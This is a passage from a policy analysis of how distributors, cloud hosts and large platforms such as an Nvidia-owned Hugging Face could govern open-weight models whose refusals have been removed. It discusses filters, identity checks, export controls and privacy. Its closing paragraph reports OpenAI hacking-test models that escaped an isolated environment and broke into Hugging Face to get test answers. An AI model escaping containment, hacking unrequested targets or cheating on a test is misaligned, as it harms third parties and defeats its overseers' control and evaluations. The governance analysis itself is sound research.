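The lightest duty is to act on notices. The site lets people report models, reviews those models, and gives the uploader a chance to reply. This takes little work because the site examines only models that someone has reported. It works best when the victim can recognise the problem. A woman who finds an adapter with her name on it can report it, but a hospital whose network has gone down will probably never learn which model the attacker used. Notices about dangerous language models would therefore have to come from security researchers, AI developers or government testers.

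Requiring documentation takes the site little extra work, since software can reject an upload that leaves a field blank. Uploaders are unlikely to complete the documentation voluntarily. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's popularity and the amount of safety information in its documentation. Only 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models had documentation that referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses.

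A useful field on the upload form would ask whether the uploader had removed or weakened the model's refusals. The uploader could lie, but a false answer is easier to prove than a harmful purpose. If the uploader said no, the site could test the model with a few dozen harmful requests and remove it for the false statement if it answered them all. A clinic that had weakened the refusals by accident while fine-tuning should get a chance to correct its answer.

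The site could also restrict access. The weakest restriction is to make users click to accept conditions, as the uploader of the remaining GLM-5.3 version did. This won't stop an attacker, but it may have legal value. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a site merely links to, and that 61.4% of the models they examined had permissive open-source licences, which leave little room for rules about use. An explicit agreement at the download page would make a use policy easier to enforce, provided the licence didn't contradict it.

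A stronger restriction would require users to prove who they are or explain why they want the model. A security company could do that in an hour and keep its access. The site would have a record of who had downloaded the most dangerous versions, though any of those people could pass the file on. Hugging Face could also keep such models out of its search results or turn off one-click deployment for them, much as Delangue first suggested for the 4chan model.

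Scanning uploads requires the site to look for problems that nobody has reported. The simplest scan searches names and descriptions for the usual labels for models without safeguards. An employee who spent ten minutes on each of the 6,500 models it found would need about 1,080 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work. A company of Hugging Face's size can afford that. Automatic removal is riskier. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of three million repositories, it would take down 30,000 harmless ones, more than four times the number of models with those labels.

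The heaviest duty is to evaluate models before publication. About 2,500 new repositories appear on Hugging Face each day. Running even the hypothetical $44 short test on all of them would cost the site about $40 million a year, and the $4,400 set of agent benchmarks would cost about $4 billion. According to Transformer, Hugging Face's annualized revenue had just reached $100 million in June 2026, so the short test would take about 40% of its revenue and the agent benchmarks would cost about 40 times its revenue.

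The site could instead test only the models most likely to be dangerous. Testing about 200 new Qwen derivatives a day at $44 each would cost $3.2 million a year. But a short test can't establish that a model is safe. CAISI needed about three weeks for GLM-5.2, and a site that held every important release that long would soon lose uploaders to one that didn't. The original developer is better placed to do the expensive tests, so a distributor could ask to see the results before publishing a highly capable base model.

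### European and American law

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a site that stores other people's files is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, as long as it acts promptly once it knows. It must let anyone report illegal content and must give uploaders reasons when it removes their files. EU governments may not impose a general duty to monitor what users store, so a law that made sites scan every upload for illegal material would be open to challenge.

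These rules apply only to illegal content, and no general EU rule makes a language model illegal just because it doesn't refuse harmful requests. Someone can report the stranger's copy of Tern, and the site can remove it under its own terms, but the report alone doesn't oblige the site to do so.

The EU has gone further on sexual images. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe a ban that the European Parliament approved on 16 June 2026 and that was due to take effect on 2 December, once member states' governments had formally adopted it. It covers AI systems designed to create non-consensual intimate images, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against creating them. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) relays the objection that a ban on "nudify apps" will miss the point, because the tools are available on Hugging Face and needn't be apps. A working Space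 looks like an AI system, so the ban may well apply to it. An adapter is much less clearly a system on its own, since it does nothing until someone combines it with a base model.

American law gives distributors more protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. It also protects a service that removes material in good faith. If the pensioner in the earlier example sued the site over the stranger's file, the site would probably argue that the weights were the stranger's information. That argument is weaker for a Space, where the site's own machines produce the answer. Section 230 doesn't protect anyone from federal criminal law or copyright claims.

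Since May 2026 the Take It Down Act has required many American platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act applies to the images, and Transformer noted in June that the US had not explicitly banned distributing the tools that make them.

### British and Australian law

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program or file made or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A host that didn't know about the file is broadly protected if it removes the file promptly after finding out. Like the sites' own policies, the offence covers a model adapted for this purpose but not a general image model that can also generate such images.

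The British Parliament has passed a ban on distributing tools for non-consensual sexual images, but Transformer reported in June 2026 that the ban was still awaiting implementation.

Neither measure is aimed at language models. For hacking, an older law may already apply. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it to break into or damage a computer. An uploader who advertises a model for criminal attacks would risk prosecution. A distributor that left the model up after receiving a detailed warning might too, though prosecutors would have to prove what it believed.

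Australia has rules specifically for model repositories. eSafety (2024) defines a "model distribution platform" as an online service that lets users upload machine learning models and exists at least partly to make such models available. The platform's terms must require uploaders to take appropriate steps against the use of their models to generate child abuse or pro-terror material. The platform must also investigate complaints and act when it learns of such use.

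Before the rules took effect, the regulator dropped some heavier duties, including a programme to develop new safety technology and a formal assessment of the site's design (eSafety, *Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard*, 2024). Respondents to the consultation had called some of the obligations disproportionate and infeasible.

GitHub told eSafety that it fell outside the definition because distributing models is not one of its purposes. It said that it blocks ordinary files larger than 100 MiB and that few people use its separate service for large files. The regulator replied that the definition covers any site that allows model uploads, even one poorly suited to them, and that supporting code counts too. This reading is sensible because an uploader can put the weights on one site and the instructions on another, and hosting only one of the two should not exempt a site from responsibility.

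In November 2025, after warnings about models that Australians had used to make child abuse material, Hugging Face changed its terms to require all account holders to reduce the risk of such misuse. It now has to enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't. The new terms apply to uploaders everywhere, so a regulator in a fairly small market changed the rules for the main distributor of open models. It could not have done the same with thousands of anonymous modifiers. However, the Australian duties don't cover models that help with hacking or fraud, and Transformer found the tools for making fake nudes seven months after the new terms were announced.

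### Reach, wrongful removals and re-uploading

Making distributors responsible gives regulators few companies to supervise, and the lighter duties cost little. eSafety compares repositories to app stores and calls them gatekeepers. In Kraakman's analysis, though, gatekeeping works only if the gatekeeper's refusal stops the wrongdoer, and a repository's refusal may only send them to another site.

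Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, while Civitai had deleted at least 50,000. So roughly a tenth of the deleted models, or less, had reappeared on the largest alternative site. Others may have moved to places where nobody counted them, and the most popular models were probably the most likely to survive. Removing models still has some value if it makes most copies harder to find, especially against people who would not know where else to look.

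A skilled attacker needs only one surviving copy of a removed model, and could also start from the original weights. Distributors can therefore reduce casual misuse much more than they can reduce the risk from determined attackers.

Heavy penalties would also encourage a site to delete useful models. Suppose it hosts 100 altered models, each with a 1% chance of leading to a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $10,000 per model, while the site may earn almost nothing from hosting it. The site would delete all 100, including any that security teams relied on. A fine for ignoring a well-founded notice avoids most of this problem, since the site can protect itself by reading the notice and making a reasonable decision. Uploaders also need a real appeal process, because a small research group can't afford to sue.

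Uneven enforcement also harms honest users, because a researcher who studies refusals can't tell from Hugging Face's record whether an altered model will stay online, and may publish it somewhere less careful. The company could fix this by stating whether its policy covers models without refusals, and at what level of ability it starts to apply. Stokel-Walker notes that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has made this more urgent.

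Even a well-run repository could do nothing about models that nobody uploads to it, such as the Welsh clinic's adapter or an altered model that criminals pass among themselves.

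## Making hosting providers responsible

A site that offers a model for download can't see what people do with it, but the model has to run on somebody's machine. If a hosting provider owns that machine, it knows something about the customer, can cut them off, and may see what they ask the model. This supervision can cover private models and models that nobody has tested. How much a provider sees depends on which service the customer buys.

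### What each service reveals

Suppose the Welsh clinic has no server of its own. It could pay a company to run Tern, and that company's software would handle every question the clinic sent over the internet and every answer it got back. It could send its consultation notes to a fine-tuning service, which would hold the notes and the adapter made from them. It could also rent a bare machine and do everything itself. The machine's owner would know who was paying, how many processors they used and for how long, but would not normally look at the notes or the model.

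| | Running a model | Fine-tuning on request | Renting out machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider sees | Prompts, answers, account | Training data, resulting model, account | Account, payments, processors, hours |
| Customer identification | For the most capable models | Before handing over weights | For large or suspicious rentals |
| Usage rules | Enforceable from prompts and answers | Enforceable from data and tests | Enforceable mainly after a complaint |
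| Filters | On every request and answer | On training data | Impractical |
| Tests | Of popular models | After every job | Impractical |
| Logs | Flagged conversations | Data source, settings, test results | Compute used by each customer |
| Cutting off access | Stops use of the model there | Stops use only if the provider kept the weights | Stops use of the machine |

Many companies sell more than one of these services. A customer who dislikes the filters on a hosted model may be able to rent a machine from the same company and run the weights there, using free software that automates most of the process. Strict duties on hosted models would therefore move some people to a service in which the provider sees much less.

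### Running a model for customers

A provider that runs models can check what people do with them instead of testing every model in advance. Suppose it offers 10,000 derivatives and handles 10 million requests a day. Running every derivative through the nine agent benchmarks would cost $44 million. If each request and its answer totaled 1,000 tokens, and a small filter model could read them for $0.10 per million tokens, the provider could filter everything for about $1,000 a day, spending nothing on derivatives that nobody used.

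The filter also works on models that no longer refuse harmful requests. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, Ansari (2026) points out that fine-tuning need not affect a separate filter, limits on each account's requests or the platform's power to suspend accounts. If someone ran the stranger's copy of Tern on a hosted service, the provider could still block its answers.

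Monitoring actual use also detects abilities that a model gains from the tools, data and computing power a user adds. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these added abilities are making testing before release less efficient. One of their examples is a complex system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's Claude Code in late 2025. A developer could hardly have tested that system before the group built it, but a company that hosts a model can watch for such activity as it happens.

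False alarms are a problem here too. Suppose 100 of the 10 million daily requests are dangerous, and the filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Each day it would flag 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, far too many for a small team to read.

The provider can do better by counting flags per account. If 100,000 customers make 100 requests each a day, an ordinary customer is wrongly flagged about once every ten days. If the errors are independent, only about 15 ordinary customers would get three or more flags on the same day. If the 100 dangerous requests came from five people making 20 each, those five would get about 18 flags each. Staff could then review about 20 accounts instead of 10,000 flagged requests.

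In practice, a filter's errors are not independent. A security researcher's legitimate requests resemble one another, so a filter that misjudges one will probably misjudge many, and users like this would fill much of the review list. A hostile user could also spread 20 requests over 20 accounts. Identity checks make that harder, so it makes sense to combine them with filters.

Filters may miss some dangerous requests. GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's attack-building tasks, which had no openly malicious wording, and a filter that screens requests by their wording could also let them through.

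### What the large providers do now

Ansari examined documentation from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as of May 2026. All four offer filters, but they work differently. AWS sells a configurable filter as a paid extra. OpenAI provides a free moderation service that developers can call before or after they use a model. Google lets customers adjust the thresholds for four kinds of harmful content, but not switch off its filter for child abuse material. Anthropic enforces its own usage policy on its servers. Someone who wants harmful answers is unlikely to choose to buy or call a filter, so a legal duty to filter would have to fall on the provider.

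Google also shows that a host can supervise a model it didn't make. When customers send images to Anthropic's models through Google's cloud, Google checks them for suspected child abuse material with its own classifier, in addition to any checks by Anthropic. A host could run similar checks on inputs to an open model whose developer is in another country or that someone has modified anonymously.

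OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to retain none of their content. Google normally keeps its logs for 90 days. For certain advanced models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, it keeps logs of prompts and answers for 60 days, whatever the developer's own policy. A hospital that discovered a break-in six months later would probably be too late to get the attacker's prompts from either company.

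All four can link a request to an account, but not necessarily to the person behind it. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents, but only in certain circumstances. When Anthropic finds a breach of its usage policy, it can slow, suspend or end the customer's access.

Ansari confirmed these features by searching the documentation for keywords and did not test how well they worked. The survey also leaves out smaller companies that run open models. If the large clouds all required filters and identity checks, a small host could attract customers by requiring neither, so a legal duty would have to cover small hosts as well.

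### Fine-tuning on request

A fine-tuning service can examine both the training data and the finished model. Checks on the data can be evaded, so the service should also test the model. OpenAI may already have a safeguard of this kind, as Fraser and colleagues suspected.

Testing refusals after each fine-tuning job would be cheap. At a dollar per million tokens, generating 300-token answers to SORRY-Bench's 440 requests would cost about 13 cents, and paying another model to judge them might cost about the same. By comparison, training the adapter in the FinLoRA project cost about $15. The service also has the base model, so it can test both versions on the same requests. If Tern fulfilled 22 of the 440 harmful requests and the clinic's version fulfilled 53, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

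The clinic would benefit from knowing this, because it might never have thought to test for weaker refusals. The provider could offer to repeat the training with some safety examples mixed in. The clinic itself would still have to check the Welsh answers and the medical advice.

How the provider should respond to a bad result depends on who will hold the weights. If the model stays on the provider's servers, the provider can put a filter around it and let the clinic keep using it. If the customer plans to download the weights, the test is the provider's last chance to prevent harm. The provider could ask who the customer is and why they need a model with weaker refusals, and decline to hand over a highly capable model without a good answer. A company training a model to recognise hate speech would have a good answer.

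Toh and Jain point out that a provider can detect and stop attacks made through its fine-tuning service. This works only if the provider keeps the weights private and the customer chooses to use the service. The stranger who removed Tern's refusals had no reason to use it.

### Renting out machines

A company that rents out machines can measure how much computing each customer does. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers work this out from their allocation logs, billing records and usage data and report it to the US government or accredited auditors twice a year. The formula is

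compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of processors

where utilisation is the fraction of the peak speed that the customer's work achieves. The total would help a regulator notice a company training a very large model. It would be much less use for finding dangerous derivatives. Vonk estimated that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. If all of that went on processors at $3 an hour, it would pay for eight of them for 50 hours. With a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation, the job would use

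10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 180,000 × 8 ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁰ operations.

A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set its reporting threshold for training a model at 10²⁶ operations, more than 170,000 times as many. Using a model to attack someone can take even less computing. In AISI's tests, each attempt by GLM-5.2 to attack a simulated company network cost about $46. A threshold low enough to catch either activity would also catch many students and small businesses.

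A customer can also stay below a threshold by dividing the work among several providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests that providers share information about their customers. This would help with large training runs, but a $46 job would fall below the threshold without being divided.

A provider that rents out machines could learn more by inspecting a customer's files or memory, but many businesses rent on the understanding that nobody will do that. A bank or a hospital might have to leave if the provider started. It is more reasonable to ask the provider to keep a record of who rented what, answer lawful requests for it, and act when someone presents evidence of misuse.

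### The case for using cloud providers as intermediaries

The idea of regulating AI through cloud companies comes from proposals about training. As Ansari recounts, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in 2023 that the US should require compute providers to run "know your customer" schemes for advanced AI development, as banks do to prevent money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and others, proposes four roles for providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing and enforcing the rules.

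Making hosting providers responsible is attractive because much of the required infrastructure already exists. Cloud companies have to measure use to bill customers, and they can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A regulator would deal with relatively few large companies, and the scheme would reach people who modify models but would never register with a government.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how an identification scheme could work. Customers would have to prove their identity and explain their purpose before a provider would give them more than a set amount of compute. The provider would also link its usage logs to customers' identities and report suspicious activity. Regulators would inspect the provider's records and systems.

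Banking also shows how much work this takes. Ansari notes that the rules against money laundering developed over thirty years in more than 200 jurisdictions, that regulators keep adjusting the thresholds for reports, and that the system copes with evasion only because countries coordinate. The comparison with banking also works better for training than for everyday use. A customer who wants thousands of processors for three months has to negotiate a contract, which gives the provider time to check the customer's background. But a provider that answers questions for a fraction of a cent each can't investigate every customer, especially when software sends most of the requests.

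Hosting providers would do better to base identity checks on the model a customer wants to use. Anyone could use a small, weak model with an ordinary account, but a customer who wanted GLM-5.3 without its refusals would have to give a verified name. The provider would need the same information about lineage and test results as a distributor with such a rule, but it would not have to guess a customer's intentions from the size of the bill.

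### How well the controls hold up

Ansari also rated twenty controls on AI models in use, including filters, usage records, access limits and cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer. Commercial providers already have the basic technology for fifteen of them. Ten could be central tools for cloud platforms and marketplaces, seven for a national regulator, and one for an industry that regulates itself.

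The controls are much weaker against capable opponents. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against one with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a state that ran the model itself, because nearly all depend on the server operator's cooperation. A dishonest hosting company could likewise turn off its filters or give a regulator false logs.

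These ratings are the judgements of one researcher, Ansari. A second person independently rated how ready seven of the controls were and gave five of them the same rating, but nobody repeated the ratings of how well the controls work against different opponents. Ansari was also deliberately strict about fine-tuning. He rated filtering as poor against people who modify models, although a filter outside the model may still work after the model is modified. That rating is probably too pessimistic for a provider that applies such a filter to every request.

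Ansari gives a more serious objection from a researcher named Alexander, who argues that highly capable open-weight models make control through a few large clouds partly obsolete, because people can run the models elsewhere. The argument is more convincing for a 27-billion-parameter model, which fits on a good laptop, than for one with 400 billion parameters, which takes up about 200 GB even at 4 bits per weight. Most people who want to use the larger model will probably have to rent machines or pay someone to run it. But they can choose a provider in another country, and some networks have no single provider because they split each request among many people's computers.

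### The privacy objection

Access that lets a provider detect criminal use also lets it read other customers' conversations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning by Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield that intrusive measures "risk infringing on civil liberties" and could entrench existing inequalities of power. Reading prompts reveals far more about individuals than measuring how many processors a company uses, and Ansari considers it closer in law to the surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is unsettled whether privacy laws such as the EU's allow monitoring as detailed as effective enforcement would require.

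A log of the clinic's prompts would be a second set of medical records, held by a company its patients have never heard of. Even if the company never misused the records, someone could steal them. The clinic's questions are also likely to set off a filter, because medicine involves poisons, overdoses and suicide.

A provider can limit the intrusion without giving up supervision. Software could check each conversation and immediately delete any it didn't flag, and staff could read the flagged ones only when an account had several. In the earlier example, they would read the conversations of about 15 innocent customers a day. That is still an intrusion, but a much smaller one than keeping every conversation for 90 days. The provider should tell those customers afterwards, unless doing so would spoil an investigation, and let them appeal against a suspension.

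Some processors can run a model in a sealed area and prove which software is running there, which may eventually let a customer confirm that a filter checked the conversation and that nobody read it. Ansari found that the components exist but that none of the four companies offered this through the services people use to query models. Sealing conversations this way would also make investigation harder, since staff could not go back and see what a suspicious customer had asked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in conflict.

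Identity checks exclude some people. A student without the right documents or a dissident who fears their government may have good reasons to use a model anonymously. This is another argument for limiting these checks to the most dangerous models.

### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could act quickly through a company that hosts its own models, but that the result could be crude. The Commerce Department issued a directive imposing export controls. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that it required a licence for exports to any foreign person, whether inside or outside the US. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, the controls took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks. According to Techdirt, the government acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors,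 told it about a way around the models' safeguards.

A better identification scheme would have helped only partly. Anthropic might have kept serving individual Americans who had proved their nationality. But an American company's account can have thousands of users, including foreign employees in the US, whom the directive also covered. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed its business customers to check the nationality of every employee who used the models.

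The directive also made hosted models look less dependable. Lawfare described a loss of trust among users worldwide that would be hard to repair. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate". Customers who follow that advice by moving to their own hardware leave the provider's supervision, so a government that uses its power over hosts too readily will be able to oversee fewer users through them.

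### Which chokepoints remain for open weights

The directive would not have worked on published weights, but Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if they target the right chokepoints, the places where a government can block access.

One candidate is the supply of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US Commerce Department rule, took effect on 19 November. It restricts the supply of advanced American chips to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. A data centre that already serves such companies on that scale must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

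This is a narrow identification rule for cloud customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a common AI processor, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Data centres that pool their resources count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by spreading processors over several sites.

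The rule could slow a Chinese company that wanted to train a large model on rented machines. It would not affect someone who rented eight processors to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, whatever their nationality. It also does not require a provider to find out which model a customer is running. The rule abolished an export category for model weights that the government had never enforced and that did not cover openly published models.

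Congress has considered going further with the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would redefine "exports" to include remote access to computing power (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If the government issued rules under it, cloud providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or licensed. As a reason for caution, Carnegie Endowment says that while Chinese companies rent from American clouds, the US government has some insight into their activities and can threaten to cut them off later.

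Much the same is true of American companies that host Chinese models. The Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make them liable for hosting these models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models. Suppose American hosts dropped GLM-5.3 because of the order. Some businesses that use it through them would switch to American models, which is presumably the aim. The rest would find a foreign host or run the model themselves, and the US government could no longer require filters on their requests or obtain logs after an attack.

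A narrower order could let American companies host GLM-5.3 if they identified its users, filtered requests and answers, and kept records of serious misuse. They would be liable for neglecting those duties but not for offering a Chinese model. An attacker could still find a foreign host that did none of this, but honest businesses would not need to use one.

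## Making large platforms responsible

A customer refused by one hosting provider can try another, and an uploader banned from one site can move to another. Moving is harder when one company owns the site, the cloud service and the software on the user's computer. Governments could therefore rely on a few large platforms, each applying one safety standard to every layer it controls.

Suppose a single company owned a large cloud service, the operating system on the user's laptop, and the site where the stranger uploaded the altered copy of Tern. If a researcher reported the copy, the company could delete the page, refuse to run the file for its cloud customers, and make the laptop show a warning before opening it. A distributor that owned just the site could only delete the page.

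### Tools that platforms already use

An app store can refuse to list a product until it meets certain conditions. Since 2024, Google has required Android apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Cloud companies also choose which models to offer in their catalogues. Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its catalogue in January 2025, nine days after the model's release, and said it had tested the model for safety. But it kept DeepSeek's own chatbot app out of its Windows store. In May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing that the company was worried about data going to China and about propaganda. Treating the two differently is reasonable, because a copy of R1 on Microsoft's servers sends nothing to DeepSeek. A single standard would also need to distinguish a model from a product built on it.

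Platforms can also warn users by default. A Mac blocks a newly downloaded program unless its developer has sent it to Apple, which scans it for known malware. The user can override the block in the settings. Software that runs models on a laptop could do the same for a model of unknown origin, or one that no longer refuses harmful requests. That wouldn't deter someone who wanted a model without refusals, but it could stop a clinic from installing the stranger's copy of Tern by mistake.

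Apple's system depends on digital signatures, and publishers can sign model files the same way. Anyone can then check who signed a file and whether it has changed since. Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue in 2025. Changing a single weight makes the signature invalid, so the volunteer who compressed Tern would have to sign the smaller copy separately. A valid signature is not evidence that a model is safe, because the stranger could sign the altered copy too. But the platform could then block everything else signed with the same key.

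A platform can also withdraw a product. In April 2024 Apple removed three apps that advertised that they could make nude images of people without their consent. Apple reviews every app before listing it, but it didn't find these until journalists at 404 Media sent it links to them.

Withdrawing a model works best when the platform also runs it. After Amazon retires a model from Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models, requests to that model fail. Withdrawal works much less well for models with open weights. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores in January 2025, after Italy's privacy regulator questioned the company, but Italians could still download its R1 model from Hugging Face.

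### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face may soon belong to a large platform. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* reports, citing Nvidia's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that shareholders will receive about $11.9 billion and employees who stay will receive up to $1 billion in share awards. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it.

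Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would combine several layers of the AI industry that separate companies now control. Hajdari, in *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn*, points out that Nvidia makes the processors that train and run almost every major AI model, and that Hugging Face distributes models and rents out computing power. Nvidia also develops models and has more than 500 of its own on the site. It would still lack a widely used operating system or phone app store, so a default warning on most laptops would depend on Apple or Microsoft.

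Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will remain open to every model builder and that developers can use any company's cloud or chips. It also says its engineers can help improve safety and model evaluation, but it doesn't say how, or which models it would remove. These commitments are in a blog post, as the technology company noze points out in *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, and later management could abandon them.

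In the filing, Nvidia also warns investors that government restrictions on models from China could materially harm Hugging Face's business. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* adds that Nvidia mentions groups lobbying for stricter controls on open-source AI. If a regulator asked Nvidia to enforce limits on open models, Nvidia would be enforcing something it has described to its shareholders as a threat.

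According to Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* (2026), the payments company Stripe also agreed in August to pay $7.5 billion for OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many open-weight models through one service.

### Money, staff and reach

A large platform can afford tests that a distributor can't. *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports* (Nolan, 2026) puts Hugging Face's revenue at roughly $150 million a year. Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion in one quarter, or about $44 million an hour. Less than an hour of that revenue would pay for a year of the hypothetical $44 test on every new repository, and about 1% of Nvidia's revenue would pay for the nine agent benchmarks instead. Nvidia could also hire biologists and security experts to judge the answers, but would still have trouble finding enough of them.

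A company that owns several layers can also combine what it learns from each. A distributor alone can't see how people use a model, and a hosting provider alone can't remove it from the site where others download it. If Nvidia's cloud staff traced several attacks to one derivative, they could tell their colleagues at Hugging Face to take it down the same day. They would need to share only the model's name and a summary of the evidence, not any customer's prompts.

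Regulators would have very few companies to supervise, all with known addresses, lawyers and a lot to lose. Uploaders would also find it harder to evade the rules, because losing access to one layer would mean losing access to the others.

Still, no single platform would reach most users. CIO Dive, a trade publication, cites a survey in which just under 30% of large businesses get their models through a hub or marketplace, while most go directly to a cloud or AI company. So owning Hugging Face would give Nvidia only part of the business market. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also have to adopt a common standard, and a smaller host could decline to follow it.

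### A company that profits from open models

Nvidia makes money when people run models, no matter who made them. Nolan explains that people who download open models usually need Nvidia's processors to run them, on their own premises or in a cloud. An investor quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* estimates that seven companies provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue. Several of them are designing their own chips. Cheap open models would bring in a wider range of customers, so Nvidia could lose some sales with every capable model it removed.

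Nvidia does have some reason to be strict. If an attacker used a model from its site to shut down a hospital, the government might impose the restrictions the filing warns about. But that incentive is weaker for harms that attract less attention. If a model helped thousands of fraudsters take $500 each from their victims, the police would be unlikely to trace most of the losses to it, and Nvidia would have little to fear from leaving it online.

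Hugging Face itself seems to have worried about depending on one company. According to Nolan, it turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor. Its backers include Amazon and two of Nvidia's competitors, AMD and Intel. But its chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached Nvidia about a sale in the summer of 2026 because he thought open-source AI needed more resources.

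### Power over competitors and speech

A company that sets safety rules for its competitors can use those rules against them. Interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average. If Nvidia held a rival's model for a three-week safety review and approved its own in two days, the rival would lose half of those six weeks. The rival would also struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate, since CAISI took about as long to assess GLM-5.2.

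The US Justice Department is already examining whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. 华尔街见闻 reports that officials are also examining whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. The inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing, but if Nvidia did tie its products this way, it could also require customers to follow its model rules to get chips.

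Similar concerns arose after Nvidia bought SchedMD, which owns Slurm, the leading open-source software for supercomputers. Reuters' *Nvidia's Buy of Main Supercomputer Software Raises AI Chip Neutrality Concerns* (2026) describes the worry that Nvidia could write updates that favour its own chips.

Making Hugging Face exclusive to Nvidia would probably drive developers away and destroy much of what Nvidia is paying for. Jon Peddie Research argues that Nvidia doesn't need exclusivity if it makes its own hardware and software so convenient that people stop using the alternatives. A safety label could contribute to that shift if Hugging Face tested models on Nvidia's processors first and marked everything else "untested".

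Ownership would also give Nvidia commercially useful information. An analyst quoted by Axios expects the company to see which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before the public does. Safety reviews could reveal even more, because developers might have to submit unpublished models and test results.

Concentrated control affects speech as well as competition. While the site, the clouds and the app stores have different owners, someone who disagrees with a removal, such as that of the singing Xi Jinping models, can publish elsewhere. That is much harder if one company controls several of them, or if all the large companies follow the same rule. Governments could also apply pressure more easily. Nvidia needs US export licences to sell some of its chips abroad, so it would have a strong reason to agree if officials privately asked it to remove a legal model.

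### Rules that only large firms can afford

A rule that applies equally to every developer can still favour the largest ones. If Nvidia required the $4,400 set of agent benchmarks for every model on Hugging Face, testing its own 500 models would cost $2.2 million, which it earns in about three minutes. A volunteer whose adapter cost $15 would probably give up. Losing volunteers would also hurt people with small computers, many of whom depend on models that volunteers have compressed.

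Even modest fees can exclude people. Apple normally charges $99 a year for the membership that developers need to get Mac programs approved. A clinic could easily pay that, but a student who publishes one small model for free might not, and an anonymous researcher might be unable to register.

The platform could pay for the tests, since one earning $44 million an hour has no good reason to charge volunteers for them. It could also vary the requirements with the model's likely abilities. A copy of a weak model would need only a signature and the name of its parent, while a derivative of GLM-5.3 would need a proper test. But a platform that pays for tests has a reason to keep their number down, and the cheapest way to do that is to reject models from people it doesn't know.

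### The July 2026 intrusion

A company that everyone depends on is also an attractive target. According to noze, Hugging Face's address is the default in the software library that developers use to download models. If the site goes down or someone tampers with it, the effects also reach the software that downloads models from it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had weakened their refusals and turned off filters it normally uses. According to OpenAI (2026), the models escaped from an isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

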